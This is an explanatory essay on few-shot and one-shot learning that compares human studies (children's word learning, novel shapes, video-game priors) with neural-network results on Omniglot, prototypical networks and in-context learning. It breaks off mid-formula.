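# Learning new patterns from few examples: people, neural networks and AI forecasts

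## What does it mean to learn a pattern from few examples?

Few-shot learning means learning a new pattern from a handful of examples, and one-shot learning means learning it from one. A pattern here is anything a learner can recognise again or sort with others of its kind, such as a face, a handwritten character, a kind of animal, a word or a rule. People are often good at this. *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning* (Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues, 2016) contrasts a child, who can learn "giraffe" from one picture in a book, with the best artificial systems of the time, which needed hundreds or thousands of examples. Some writers on artificial intelligence conclude from this contrast that machines which need so much more data must still be far from learning as people do. Whether this follows depends on what counts as learning a pattern and which examples are counted.

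### Four tasks under one name

Suppose a woman looks at a card bearing one letter of a script she cannot read. An experimenter can then ask her to do quite different things. Picking the same card out of a pile takes only a memory of that image. To pick out the same letter in other people's handwriting, she has to decide which differences between two drawings matter, and the one card she saw doesn't directly show her that. The experimenter can also ask her to write the letter, or to invent another that would pass as belonging to the same script. If the experimenter instead shows her a few singular words with their plurals and asks for the plural of a word she has never met, she has to look for a rule.

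The label "few-shot learning" covers recognising an item again, sorting new members of a category, producing new members, and inferring a rule. Success at one is weak evidence of success at the others. For example, a computer that stores the image file of a card will find the identical card every time, but may still be very bad at recognising handwriting.

The ARC-AGI puzzles, described in the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), are a widely used test of rule inference. Each puzzle in the first two editions consists of a few pairs of coloured grids, up to 30 cells by 30. The test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the left grid of each pair into the right one, then apply it to a new grid. People take about 30 seconds on average for a puzzle from the 2019 edition and about 300 seconds for one from 2025. The third edition replaces the pairs with small interactive games that come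 without instructions, and it scores players by the number of actions they need to solve them. Counting actions is a reasonable extension of the idea of learning from few examples, but it uses a different unit.

### A 5-way 1-shot test

The standard way to test whether a learner can sort new members of a category is the N-way K-shot test. The learner receives K labelled examples of each of N new categories, then sorts new items among them. In a 5-way 1-shot test with handwritten characters, the learner gets one labelled drawing of each of five unfamiliar characters. These five drawings are called the support set. The learner then assigns one of the five labels to each drawing in the query set, which contains new drawings of the same characters by other people. Random guessing is right one time in N on average, or 20% of the time here. The experimenter repeats the procedure with new sets of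 five characters and averages the results. Galan-Cuenca, Saval-Calvo and Gallego (2026) ran 4,000 such rounds for each experiment in *Are We Really Doing Few-Shot Learning?*.

More ways make the test harder. With 20 characters, the chance level drops to 5%, and there are more wrong answers that might resemble the right one. More shots make the test easier, because several drawings of one character show how much it can vary, and the chance level stays the same. Vinyals and colleagues tested a very crude method that compares drawings pixel by pixel and picks the closest match. On Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters, it scored 41.7% in the 5-way 1-shot test. Its score rose to 63.2% with five examples per character, and fell to 26.7% with 20 characters and one example of each. Percentages from tests with different numbers of categories can't be compared directly, because 26.7% is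 more than five times the chance level of 5%, while 41.7% is only about twice the chance level of 20%.

The format also only requires the learner to choose which of the five categories fits best, so it doesn't test whether the learner can recognize an item that belongs to none of them. A child who has learned "giraffe" has to know which things aren't giraffes.

### How a trained network can use a few new examples

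An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as an image, into an output, such as a label, by passing numbers through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, then adds up the results and sends a value on. Writers often compare a parameter with a synapse, a connection between two nerve cells whose strength can change with learning, though the likeness is loose. A new network usually starts with random parameters and gives useless answers. In training, an algorithm measures the error on some examples, shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced it, and repeats this many times. Vinyals and colleagues attribute the slow learning of ordinary networks mostly to this procedure, because it takes many small updates to incorporate each example into the parameters.

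Language models are neural networks that process text as tokens, which are usually short words or parts of words. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of their training, they learn to predict a large body of text token by token. Researchers also call it pretraining when they train a network on one set of images before training it on another. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) explains that after pretraining on a related task, the network's weights are no longer random and its error starts lower, so it can learn the new task from fewer samples.

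Once pretraining is over, there are three main ways for the network to use a few examples of something new.

One method is fine-tuning, which continues to change the network's parameters. *A Comprehensive Survey of Challenges and Opportunities of Few-Shot Learning* (2025) describes the usual approach as starting from the pretrained weights and retraining on the small new data set at a reduced learning rate, that is, in smaller steps. The danger is overfitting, because a network with many parameters can fit five images perfectly by relying on incidental details of those images. Vinyals and colleagues found heavy overfitting when they fine-tuned on the support set alone, but with strong safeguards against it, fine-tuning still helped somewhat. The accuracy of one of their comparison networks rose from 80.0% to 82.3% on the 5-way 1-shot character test, and from 95.0% to 98.4% with five examples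 per character.

Another way is to leave the parameters alone and compare new items with stored examples. The pretrained network converts every image into a list of numbers, which one can picture as a point in a space, and good pretraining places images of the same sort close together. Learning a new character then means storing one more point. In the simplest form of the method that Vinyals and colleagues proposed, the prediction for a new item x̂ is

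ŷ = Σ a(x̂, xᵢ) yᵢ

where the xᵢ are the stored examples, the yᵢ are their labels, and a(x̂, xᵢ) is a weight that grows with the similarity between the new item and the stored one. The weights add up to 1. Say the similarities to five stored characters are 0.9, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0. The formula for the weights raises e to the power of each similarity and divides by the sum, so the first character gets a weight of 0.36 and the others between 0.14 and 0.18. The answer is the first character. Nothing in this calculation is slow or needs many examples, but it works only if the space is a good one, and the space comes from pretraining.

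The third is in-context learning. A user puts the examples into the prompt, the text a language model receives before it answers, and the model learns the task from them through temporary activity in the network. The model's parameters don't change, and a new conversation starts without the examples.

These methods suit different amounts of data. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) compared fine-tuning with in-context learning on 23 difficult language tasks. With 30 examples, a model with 9 billion parameters averaged 57.1% correct when the examples were in the prompt and 52.8% after fine-tuning. With about 150 examples, fine-tuning did better, averaging 69.7% against 56.6% in context. Fine-tuning the model on prompts that themselves contained examples beat both methods, averaging 68.7% with 30 examples and 78.7% with about 150.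 The number of examples a model needs therefore depends partly on how its users use them.

### Why sample efficiency depends on the prior

Sample efficiency is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. It has a definite value only once we specify the learner's prior, which is whatever the learner brings to a task before the first example, whether built in or learned earlier.

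The number of examples a learner needs depends on what it has already learned. Suppose a learner must find the one correct hypothesis among about a million equally likely ones, and each example rules out half of those remaining. It needs 20 examples, because 2 to the power of 20 is roughly a million. If earlier experience has already cut the list to eight, the same learning method needs only three. In this sense, sample efficiency is "poorly defined without a specification of priors", as a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, puts it.

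The standard illustration is a teenager learning to drive. In his June 2026 essay *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Dwarkesh Patel estimates that she needs about 20 hours of practice. Including the sixteen years before her first lesson, at sixteen waking hours a day, raises the total to roughly 93,000 hours, more than 4,000 times as many. During those years she learned what a road is, how fast things approach and what other people tend to do next. Patel holds that even with those years counted, she has used a thousand to ten thousand times less data than Waymo's and Tesla's self-driving systems. Counting earlier experience therefore does not necessarily close the gap, though an hour of childhood is hard to compare with an hour of recorded driving.

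Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues tested how much the prior helps people in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018). They built a small platform game with ladders, enemies, a key and a door, and recruited 120 people for each of several versions. With ordinary graphics, players finished in 1.8 minutes on average and died 3.3 times. Another version kept the same layout and rules but used colours and textures that hid what was an object, a ladder or an enemy. Its players averaged about 20 minutes and 40 deaths. Many of them gave up, so the true slowdown may be larger.

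In a simpler game, the same researchers could also test a reinforcement-learning program, which learns by trial and reward and had no prior knowledge of the world. It took about 4 million actions whether or not the graphics made sense. People took about 3,000 actions with meaningful graphics and 6,500 without. Removing the meaning from the graphics roughly halved people's advantage, but the program still needed about 600 times as many actions as they did. It is hard to say how much of this remaining advantage also came from prior knowledge, because the players had still spent their lives among solid objects and falling things, and most had presumably used arrow keys before.

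Networks show the same dependence. Galan-Cuenca and colleagues ran few-shot tests on networks of three designs, using eight image collections and varying only the pretraining. Pretraining on other categories from the same collection raised accuracy by an average of 33.41 percentage points over no pretraining, and pretraining on a different collection raised it by 23.75 points. In both cases, the test categories were new to the networks. The "1" in a "1-shot" score is the number of labelled examples per category and excludes the thousands of pretraining images that contributed much of the accuracy.

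What counts as a prior is also open to dispute. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) distinguishes two standards for judging a system on unfamiliar situations. Under the first, the situation only has to be new to the system. Under the second, which is stricter, it must also be new to the system's developer, since a developer can build in knowledge that the system never had to learn. Chollet applies the stricter standard to people too, treating evolution as the developer.

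### The next pattern and the lifetime total

"People need less data" can refer to marginal data or total data. Marginal data is what a learner needs to learn one more pattern, given everything it has already learned. Total data is everything it has learned from so far. The 20 hours of driving practice are marginal data, and the 93,000 hours are total data.

For language, Patel estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens by adulthood, compared with tens to hundreds of trillions for a leading model. These are totals, so a trained model could still need very few examples to learn one more pattern. The same kind of model can often pick up an unfamiliar notation from one example in its prompt, according to *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*. Patel thinks that trained models also need many examples for each new skill, because AI companies pay hundreds of experts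 to write examples for each skill they want a model to have, whereas an educated person does not need a hundred professors to learn another programming language.

These two claims about marginal data conflict less than they seem to, because the model has the notation only while it is in the prompt but retains what it learns from the experts' examples in its parameters. A person who learns a notation from one example may still know it next week, so a fair comparison of marginal data requires specifying how long the learning must last and how good the performance must be.

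### From less data to human-like generalisation

Many people reason that because humans learn from much less data than neural networks do, current methods must be far from human-like generalisation. *AI Learning Efficiency*, a page on the website of Wellesley College's computer science department, makes a strong version of this argument about language. It claims that the approach behind large language models is fundamentally incompatible with learning a language from mere millions of tokens, and that anything that manages this will either start from a model that has already had more data or rely on other techniques. The AI researcher Steven Byrnes, commenting on the LessWrong post, accepts that 30 hours of driving lessons and the training data of a self-driving car are not comparable. He instead holds prior experience fixed, arguing that no general learning algorithm known today could spend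 the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, and then learn to drive a real car as well as a person from 30 hours of practice.

Byrnes's version is harder to answer, because pointing to the teenager's childhood does not rebut it. The shorter version leaves open whether "less data" means marginal or total data, and whether the difference comes from the prior or from the way of learning. It also moves from an amount of data to a kind of ability. Generalisation means performing well on cases that differ from those one learned from, and Chollet grades it by how large the difference is. In local generalisation, a system handles new items of a familiar kind, such as new photographs of cats and dogs after training on many others. In extreme generalisation, it handles entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with anything it has met before.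 A 5-way 1-shot test on characters, after pretraining on other characters from the same collection, is much closer to local generalisation. A network could equal people on that test and still fail at unfamiliar tasks. In principle, a network trained on far more text than any person could read might also handle new tasks about as well as people do.

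## How fast do people learn new patterns, and when are they slow?

People learn some patterns from a single example and need thousands of trials for others. The clearest evidence of fast learning comes from adults who sort or draw unfamiliar shapes, and from small children who hear a new word once. How well people do depends a good deal on how soon the experimenters test them and how many wrong answers they include among the choices.

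### Unfamiliar shapes and images

In *One-shot categorization of novel object classes in humans*, Morgenstern, Schmidt and Fleming (2019) invented 20 classes of shape to test how people judge unfamiliar categories. They showed 500 people recruited online a test shape next to either one or 16 members of a class, and asked whether it belonged to the same class. *A dataset for evaluating one-shot categorization of novel object classes* (Morgenstern, Schmidt and Fleming, 2020) describes the design in more detail. The researchers started each class with one silhouette that had several limbs, and made further members by changing the position, length, width and direction of the limbs. The test shapes ranged over 25 steps from very similar to very different. Each person judged each class once, then completed two extra trials meant to catch careless answers.

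A single shape isn't enough to determine which other shapes belong to its class, so this experiment measures how people extend a class more than how often they are right. People's answers changed in a regular way with the number of examples and with how much the examples varied. The researchers tried to predict these answers with two computer models. One used more than 100 measurements of shape, and the other was AlexNet, a neural network that recognises objects in photographs. With 16 examples, both models' predictions matched people's answers without any adjustment. With one example, they matched only if the researchers gave each class its own weighting of features. Morgenstern and colleagues conclude that people who have only one example actively work out what is characteristic of that particular object. They infer this from the failure of two models, however, and a model with a better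 fixed set of features might not have needed the adjustment.

If people pick out what is characteristic of one object, they should be able to use it to invent others of the same kind. In *One-shot generalization in humans revealed through a drawing task* (Tiedemann, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2022), 17 people saw eight unfamiliar shapes, one at a time, and drew 12 new members of the same category for each, producing 1,632 drawings. When other people saw one of these drawings beside a deliberate copy of the original shape, they identified the copy 95% of the time, which suggests that the drawings were more than sloppy copies. Another 15 people sorted 320 of the drawings by the shape that had inspired them. They were right 86% of the time, against a chance level of 12.5%, and 79% of the time on the quarter of the drawings that looked least like the originals.

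The researchers also asked ten people to mark the most distinctive parts of each shape, such as a spike or a twirl, and the ten largely agreed. When the researchers replaced a drawing's least distinctive part with one from another category, a new group sorted 69% of the drawings correctly. This fell to 32% when they replaced the most distinctive part, even though that part was often only a small piece of the outline.

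Tiedemann and colleagues take these results as evidence that people infer a generative model, a kind of mental recipe for making members of the category. But people could also have made the drawings more simply, by keeping the twirl and changing the rest. The researchers designed the eight shapes by hand and gave some of them striking parts, which they acknowledge may be rarer in natural objects. The sorters also only had to pick the best match among eight quite different originals, as in an N-way test.

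Part of this ability may come before language. *Perception of an object's global shape is best described by a model* reports that infants who had gotten used to a single new object then grouped other objects by their "shape skeleton", roughly the arrangement of an object's main axes. The paper leaves open whether the infants had learned a category or only found some objects more alike than others.

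Recognising the same object under new conditions is a narrower skill. *Scale and translation-invariance for novel objects in human vision* tested people who had never learned the Korean script by flashing Korean letters to them. After one exposure, they could recognise a letter at a different size, but less well at a different position. In *How well do rudimentary plasticity rules predict adult visual object learning?*, people learned to tell two new objects apart using one picture of each. This training was "one-shot" only in the number of pictures, because it took ten trials with feedback. People then saw pictures in which the object had moved, turned, changed size or stood against another background.

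One look can also change how an image appears from then on, which psychologists call one-shot perceptual learning. Viewers often can't recognize anything in a photograph converted into pure black and white patches. After seeing the original, they see the dog or face in the patches almost immediately. They already knew what dogs and faces look like, so they only had to learn how this one image relates to something familiar.

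### New words, and how long they last

The average English speaker knows more than 60,000 words by age 17, according to a figure cited in *Young children retain fast mapped object labels* (Holland, Simpson and Riggs, 2015). That is almost ten new words a day from birth, so children can't need hundreds of examples of each. Psychologists call the first quick link a child makes between a word and its meaning "fast mapping".

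The experiment behind the term "fast mapping" is weaker evidence of fast learning than one might expect. In *Acquiring a Single New Word*, Carey and Bartlett (1978) had nursery teachers ask 19 three-year-olds, in passing, to fetch the "chromium" tray, which was olive green, and not the one in a familiar colour. When asked seven to ten days later to find the chromium one among nine colours, eight of the children (42%) picked olive. But so did 30% of a group of children who had never heard the word, presumably because olive looked odd, and the difference was not statistically significant. After two more encounters with the word ten weeks later, ten of the 19 picked olive. Only one child had fully learned the word by then, and eight showed no sign of having learned anything.

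Carey and Bartlett still saw traces of learning from the single exposure. Of the eight children who understood questions about which words name colours, four said that "chromium" was a colour and that a nonsense word was not. In Carey and Bartlett's account, a child quickly stores a fragment of what there is to know about a word and fills in the rest over months.

Names for objects seem to be easier. In a 1997 study by Markson and Bloom, described by Holland and colleagues, an experimenter showed three- and four-year-olds and adults four familiar objects and six new ones, and called one of the new ones a "koba". A month later, both groups could still pick out the koba. They could also pick out an object they had been told was a present from the experimenter's uncle, so this kind of memory is not limited to words. But after a month, children did no better than chance at remembering which object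 a sticker belonged on.

Vlach and Sandhofer (2012), in *Fast mapping across time*, used the same kind of game and got a different result. They had 54 three-year-olds and 54 students measure unfamiliar objects with pennies or string, and called one of the objects a "koba" once. A third of each group took a test immediately, a third after a week and a third after a month. Most of the children and nearly all of the adults found the koba in the immediate test. Far fewer did after a week or a month, and the decline was steepest at the start, as in ordinary forgetting.

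Vlach and Sandhofer suspect that earlier experimenters unintentionally made children less likely to forget. Some had named the object up to nine times, drawn special attention to it, got the child to work out or say the word, or given a reminder just before the test. If Vlach and Sandhofer are right, several well-known demonstrations of learning from one exposure involved more than one exposure, or at least an unusually memorable one.

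How long children remember a new word also depends on what it refers to. Holland and colleagues taught each of 354 three- and four-year-olds one new word for an object, a colour, a shape or a texture. Five minutes later, the children remembered all four kinds of word better than chance, but after a week they did so only for the names of objects. Younger children forget even faster. Munro, Baker and colleagues (2012) note in *Why word learning is not fast* that children rarely remember a word for as long as five minutes after first linking it to its meaning. They gave the two- and three-year-olds in their study six exposures to each word.

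Remembering a word for a long time usually takes repeated practice, and some children need more than others. Gordon, Lowry and colleagues (2022) taught nine words to 43 children aged four to six over consecutive days (*Word Learning by Preschool-Age Children*). Some children had learned more words than others by the end of the first day, but after that, the children improved at a similar rate.

### When people need hundreds or thousands of trials

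The three-year-olds who heard "chromium" already knew a few colour words, or in some cases just one. Carey and Bartlett contrast them with 11 children of about the same age who knew none. Mabel Rice taught these children "red" and "green" for her 1978 dissertation. They needed 85 trials on average before they could answer "red" when Rice pointed to a red object and asked its colour, and 52 more for "green". They then had to tell the two apart. Four still could not after 1,000 trials over several weeks, and the others took 430 trials on average.

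Carey and Bartlett infer that a child has to know at least one colour word before they can fast-map another. Knowing more colour words didn't help in their experiment, where children who knew nine or more learned "chromium" no better than children who knew four or fewer. The comparison with Rice's pupils is imperfect, because a child who knows no colour words at three may be a slower learner in other ways, and because Rice used a stricter test. Still, colour words are an example of a kind of pattern that is very slow to learn the first time and much faster afterwards.

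Meister (2022), in *Learning, fast and slow*, compared such differences across many tasks and species. He plotted how complex each task is against how many rewarded trials the learner needs. He measures complexity in bits, where one bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. If a learner has to match each of m situations with the right one of n actions, the complexity is

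C = m log₂ n

A child who matches 26 animal names with 26 pictures gains 4.7 bits (log₂ 26) with each name. A task where an animal must turn left for one signal and right for another has a complexity of 2 bits.

The tasks fall into two groups. In the first, learners pick up about one bit per rewarded trial. This group includes children learning animal names, mice that learn a 9-bit route through a maze after about ten rewards, and rats that learn to fear a sound after one electric shock. In the second, the rate is a ten-thousandth of a bit per trial or less. For example, a mouse that must turn a small wheel left or right depending on where a shape appears on a screen gets only 85% right after about 10,000 trials. The wheel task has a simpler structure than the maze, so the slow tasks are not the more complex ones.

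Most of the slow cases are laboratory animals. The main human example is a professional golfer, who can put a ball within five yards of a target 100 yards away. If the ball could land anywhere within 200 yards, she is choosing among about 1,600 landing spots, which is 11 bits. Meister assumes that learning to do this takes five years at 100 shots a day, or more than 180,000 shots. He calls the figure a rough estimate and a lower bound, because real shots start from many positions on the course. Rice's pupils fall between the fast and slow cases. By the same formula, telling red from green is a 2-bit task, so the pupils who succeeded learned roughly 0.005 bits per trial.

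The measure counts only rewarded trials, so it leaves out the hundreds of failed actions a cat may try before it first escapes from a puzzle box. It also depends on how many alternatives the experimenter assumes. A name carries 4.7 bits in a book of 26 animals, but would carry about 16 if the child had to choose among 60,000 words. These choices can change an estimate severalfold, or perhaps a hundredfold for the cat, but they are unlikely to remove a 10,000-fold gap in a comparison with machines.

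Meister proposes that animals may learn some tasks slowly because they find them implausible. Nothing in a mouse's life suggests that turning a wheel towards a shape produces water. If the mouse considers this a thousand times less likely than a more natural connection, it should demand evidence a thousand times stronger. Implausibility can't be the whole explanation, because evidence from separate trials multiplies. If each trial only doubled the odds in favour of the right rule, ten trials would overcome the thousandfold difference. The mouse must also learn very little from each trial, and Meister says this might happen because it experiences many things at once. If it happens to itch three times in a row on the side where water appears, it may follow the itch for a while.

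People are also slow when they don't yet know which differences to look for. Trainee radiologists study scans for years, and an adult who can recognise one Korean letter after seeing it briefly still needs a lot of practice to read Korean fluently. People also learn a category faster when its rule uses one separate feature, such as size, than when they have to combine information from several features (Soto and Ashby, 2019).

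### What happens when familiar cues disappear

These tasks differ in almost every way, not only in prior knowledge. The video-game experiment by Dubey and colleagues is more informative because the researchers kept the game's layout and goal the same while removing one familiar cue after another. They told players to finish as quickly as possible using the arrow keys, but not that finishing required fetching a key and taking it to a door.

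| Version of the game | Minutes to finish | Deaths | Different game states visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary graphics | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Ladders that need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 | 5,942 |
| Plain coloured blocks in place of objects and ladders | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Empty space that looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins for enemies and fire for ladders | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
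| Empty space as above, and no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
| Plain blocks among many identical-looking decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| None of these visual cues | 20 | 40 | about 27,000 |

The players' routes help explain the slowdown. With ordinary graphics, nearly everyone went to the key before the door. When both were plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first. The blocks didn't show players what they had to do, so they had to find out by wandering around. In the version without any of the visual cues, players moved almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the game.

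Dubey and colleagues conclude that general assumptions matter more than specific knowledge about keys or ladders. They rank the assumption that distinct objects are worth exploring first, followed by the assumption that things which look alike behave alike. The ranking depends on whether one measures the added playing time in minutes or as a proportion. The version with decoys also lacked the meaningful pictures, so it should be compared with the plain-block version. The decoys added 3.4 minutes to that version, more than the 2.5 minutes that plain blocks added to the original. However, the decoys multiplied the playing time by 1.8, less than the 2.4 for plain blocks. The ranking does match the order in which infants acquire these abilities, from a basic notion of objects at two months to fast recognition of particular objects at about 18 to 24 months, but with so few items this could be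 a coincidence.

People might also have been slower because the altered games were harder to look at. To check this, the researchers tested their reinforcement-learning program on smaller versions. The program took about as long without meaningful pictures, without distinct objects or with disguised empty space as it did with the original graphics, but it needed nearly twice as many actions when similar things no longer looked alike. The researchers attribute this to its neural network, which is designed to treat a visual pattern the same way wherever it appears. So the program, like people, was slower when the game violated its built-in assumption.

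The experiment shows that adults rely heavily on prior knowledge in this game, but not how much of that knowledge they were born with or how fast a person without it would learn. Even the hardest version kept normal gravity and arrow keys. In separate tests, turning the game on its side or reversing the keys raised the playing time to about three minutes. Dubey and colleagues did not test what players know about other people's intentions, or gaming conventions such as moving up and to the right usually meaning progress. They also stopped everyone after 30 minutes, which limited the slowdown they could measure.

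### When one example is enough

One example is enough when one explanation for it is much better than the others. In *Neural Computations Mediating One-Shot Learning in the Human Brain*, 47 adults saw series of pictures followed by outcomes and judged which picture had caused which outcome. When a new picture appeared in the same round as a new outcome, most of them immediately judged that the new picture had caused the new outcome. They were less ready to credit the new picture when the outcome was familiar and other pictures could also explain it.

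People can often narrow down the possible hypotheses for each other by talking. Meister points out that a person who hears the rules of a card game plays decently within minutes, while a monkey would need months to learn them from rewards. Hearing the rules eliminates nearly all of the competing hypotheses before the first hand, so counting the hands a person has played would leave out most of the information they received.

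People may soon forget what they learned from an example, even if it was easy to interpret. When children see a familiar object beside a new one and hear an unknown word, they usually assume the word means the new object. *Where's the Advantage?* found that both children and adults forgot words faster when they had worked them out this way than when they had matched them to objects by other means. Studies therefore need to test separately how quickly people understand something new and how long they remember it.

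The learner's assumptions also have to fit the task. Dubey and colleagues gave 30 people a simple game that showed a robot and a princess. The players assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. Other rewards were hidden in the empty space, and a program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as the players did.

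## How do neural networks do on the same recognition tests?

On the best-known test of learning new characters, people and a specially designed program had error rates below 5% in 2015, while the neural networks of the time had error rates of 8% or more. Networks have since done better than people on this test, though often with more background training than the original rules allowed. When people and networks learned to tell new objects apart, many networks did as well as people after about a hundred examples, but all of them did worse after the first few.

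### Twenty characters from one alphabet

*Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2015) introduced the Omniglot collection and a test for people and machines. Omniglot holds 1,623 characters from 50 alphabets, including Hebrew, Korean and Greek. It has 20 drawings of each character, stored both as images and as recordings of the pen's path.

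In the test, the learner gets one drawing of an unfamiliar character and has to find the same character among 20 drawings by someone else. All 20 come from the same alphabet, so several may look alike. Before the test, a program can study a "background set" of 964 characters from 30 other alphabets.

People chose the wrong drawing 4.5% of the time. *The Omniglot challenge* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2019) treats this figure as an upper limit on people's error rate, because participants answered quickly and earned nothing for accuracy. The program that the three researchers had designed for the task had an error rate of 3.3%. A simple convolutional network, which looks for the same visual features everywhere in an image, had an error rate of 13.5%. The best network at the time, trained on many altered copies of the background characters, had an error rate of 8.0%.

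### A program that draws characters

The researchers' program, Bayesian Program Learning (BPL), represents a character as a set of instructions for drawing it. To invent a character, BPL chooses how many strokes to use and builds each one from short pen movements like those in the background recordings. It then chooses how each stroke attaches to the earlier ones, for example at the end of the first stroke or partway along it. Each time BPL draws the character, it follows the instructions with small random variations, like those in a person's handwriting.

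To recognise a character, BPL has to work in the opposite direction, from the image to the instructions. It scores possible instructions by Bayes' rule:

P(instructions | image) ∝ P(image | instructions) × P(instructions)

The first factor on the right is how likely the instructions are to produce this image. The second, the prior, is how plausible the instructions are given the characters in the background set. For example, two long strokes that cross and four short strokes that meet in the middle would both produce a cross, but if people in the background set usually draw crosses with two strokes, BPL gives the two-stroke version a much higher score. It then checks which of the 20 test drawings these instructions could most easily have produced. They are likely to produce a tilted cross with one long arm, but not a T.

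The same instructions also let BPL draw new examples of a character it had seen once. Judges who compared these with people's drawings correctly identified the machine's 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and only three of the 48 judges did reliably better than chance. Judges scored 49% on new characters that BPL had invented to fit an unfamiliar alphabet, and 59% when they judged how BPL had broken a character down into strokes.

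As of 2019, no single network had been tried on all of these tasks. Some could draw new examples of a character, but Lake and colleagues found that the drawings often varied too much or too little. The researchers doubted that the drawings would pass a test in which judges compared them with people's, but nobody had run that test.

BPL had an advantage over the networks because its designers built in the knowledge that characters consist of pen strokes and trained it on the pen recordings, while the networks had only the images. People who take the test also know how pens work, so this may make BPL a better model of people. But under the stricter of Chollet's two standards, which counts what a developer already knew, much of BPL's score is due to its designers. The score shows how much the right prior can help with handwriting, but little about how a machine could acquire such a prior for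 animals or tools.

### Later networks and an easier test

Later networks had much lower error rates, partly because they were tested on an easier version that Vinyals and colleagues introduced in 2016. In this version, the characters in each round came from different alphabets, which makes them easier to tell apart. The networks also trained on more alphabets and on rotated copies of each background character, which counted as new characters. Together, these additions raised the number of background characters from 964 to 4,800.

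To see how much these changes mattered, Lake and colleagues retrained one of the best new methods, the prototypical network, under the original rules. The table gives error rates in the 20-way one-shot test.

| Learner | One alphabet, 964 background characters | One alphabet, about 146 background characters | One alphabet, 3,856 background characters | Mixed alphabets, 4,800 background characters |
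|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.5% | – | – | – |
| BPL | 3.3% | 4.2% | – | – |
| Simple convolutional network (2015) | 13.5% | 23.2% | – | – |
| Prototypical network (2017) | 13.7% | 30.1% | 6.0% | 4.0% |
| Attentive recurrent comparator (2017) | – | – | 1.5% | 2.5% |

Under the original rules, the prototypical network did no better than the simple network from 2015. Its error rate of 4.0% on the new version is therefore very weak evidence about whether it had caught up with people. Adding rotated characters alone more than halved its errors on the original test. When the background set shrank to five alphabets, it got almost a third of the answers wrong, while BPL hardly got worse.

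The attentive recurrent comparator, a network that switches repeatedly between two images to compare them, made fewer errors than people even when all the characters came from one alphabet. It had trained on rotated characters and on stretched and shifted copies. *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* (2021) described a network that beat people's score on the original test without these extra training images, by comparing parts of one image with parts of the other. So networks can now pick out a new character as well as people do, at least after training on 30 alphabets.

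Neural networks have little room left to improve on the versions of these tests that most researchers use. *OmniPrint* (Sun, Tu and Guyon, 2022) reports almost perfect scores on Omniglot and offers a harder collection of printed characters as a replacement.

Lake and colleagues argue that the version with five background alphabets is the fairest comparison, because most people can read only one or a few alphabets. This is a good reason not to give networks 4,800 characters, but the number of background alphabets measures only a small part of what people bring to the test. A person who takes it has also spent decades looking at faces, tools and road signs, while these networks had seen only characters.

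### Learning by comparison with prototypes

A prototypical network represents each new category by the average of its examples. Suppose a trained network turns every image into two numbers (real networks use hundreds or thousands). It has to learn to tell a coati, a long-nosed relative of the raccoon, from a numbat, a small striped marsupial.

1. The network converts three pictures of coatis into the points (2, 8), (4, 6) and (3, 7), and three pictures of numbats into (7, 2), (9, 4) and (8, 3).
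2. The average of the coati points is (3, 7), and the average of the numbat points is (8, 3). These averages are the prototypes.
3. The network converts a new picture into the point (5, 6).
4. This point is about 2.2 units from the coati prototype and 4.2 from the numbat prototype, so the answer is "coati".

All the learning consists of computing two averages, and if a fourth picture of a coati arrives, only the coati average has to move.

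The matching method of Vinyals and colleagues instead keeps every example and weighs each by its similarity to the new item. With one example per category, the average is that example, and the two methods differ only in how they measure distance. With several examples, averaging reduces the effect of quirks in a single example, such as a branch that hides half of a coati, but it also discards information about how much coatis vary.

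Psychologists have argued for decades about whether people compare new things with an average or with remembered examples. In *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*, Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022) compared both methods using a trained network's features. Averages worked better when there were few examples and the members of a category varied in many ways. The number of examples needed for the single nearest stored example to work better than the average grows exponentially with the number of directions in which members vary. By the researchers' fitted formula, it is about 7 per category with 20 directions and about 55 with 40.

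Earlier laboratory experiments had supported the idea that people rely on remembered examples, but they mostly used artificial shapes that varied in a few ways and gave people many examples. That could explain why the results differ, so the findings may not conflict about how people learn.

### Predicting errors from the geometry of features

Sorscher and colleagues also wanted to explain why a method as simple as comparison with prototypes works so well. They took a network that had learned to sort photographs into 1,000 categories and tested it on pairs of categories drawn from 1,000 new ones. The method was right 92.0% of the time with one example of each category and 98.6% with five, where chance would be 50%. When they used raw pixels or an untrained network instead, accuracy was about 50% to 65%. Networks trained on more categories were also better at learning new ones.

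The researchers cite earlier studies in which people scored in the same range, 90% to 95%, after a few exposures, but those people sorted different images in different tests.

Their theory treats each category as a cloud of points, with one point for each possible picture of, say, a coati. For a picture from one of two categories, it predicts the error from four properties of the clouds:

- **Signal (S)** is the squared distance between the centres of the two clouds, relative to the size of the cloud that the picture belongs to. More distance means fewer errors.
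- **Bias (B)** reflects a difference in size between the clouds. With few examples, a picture from the more varied category is more likely to end up in the wrong one.
- **Dimension (D)** is roughly the number of directions in which the cloud spreads out. More directions mean fewer errors.
- **Overlap (O)** measures how far a cloud spreads along the line between the two centres. More overlap means more errors.

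With m examples per category, these properties combine into a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = ½ (S + B/m) / √(1/(Dm) + O′/m + O)

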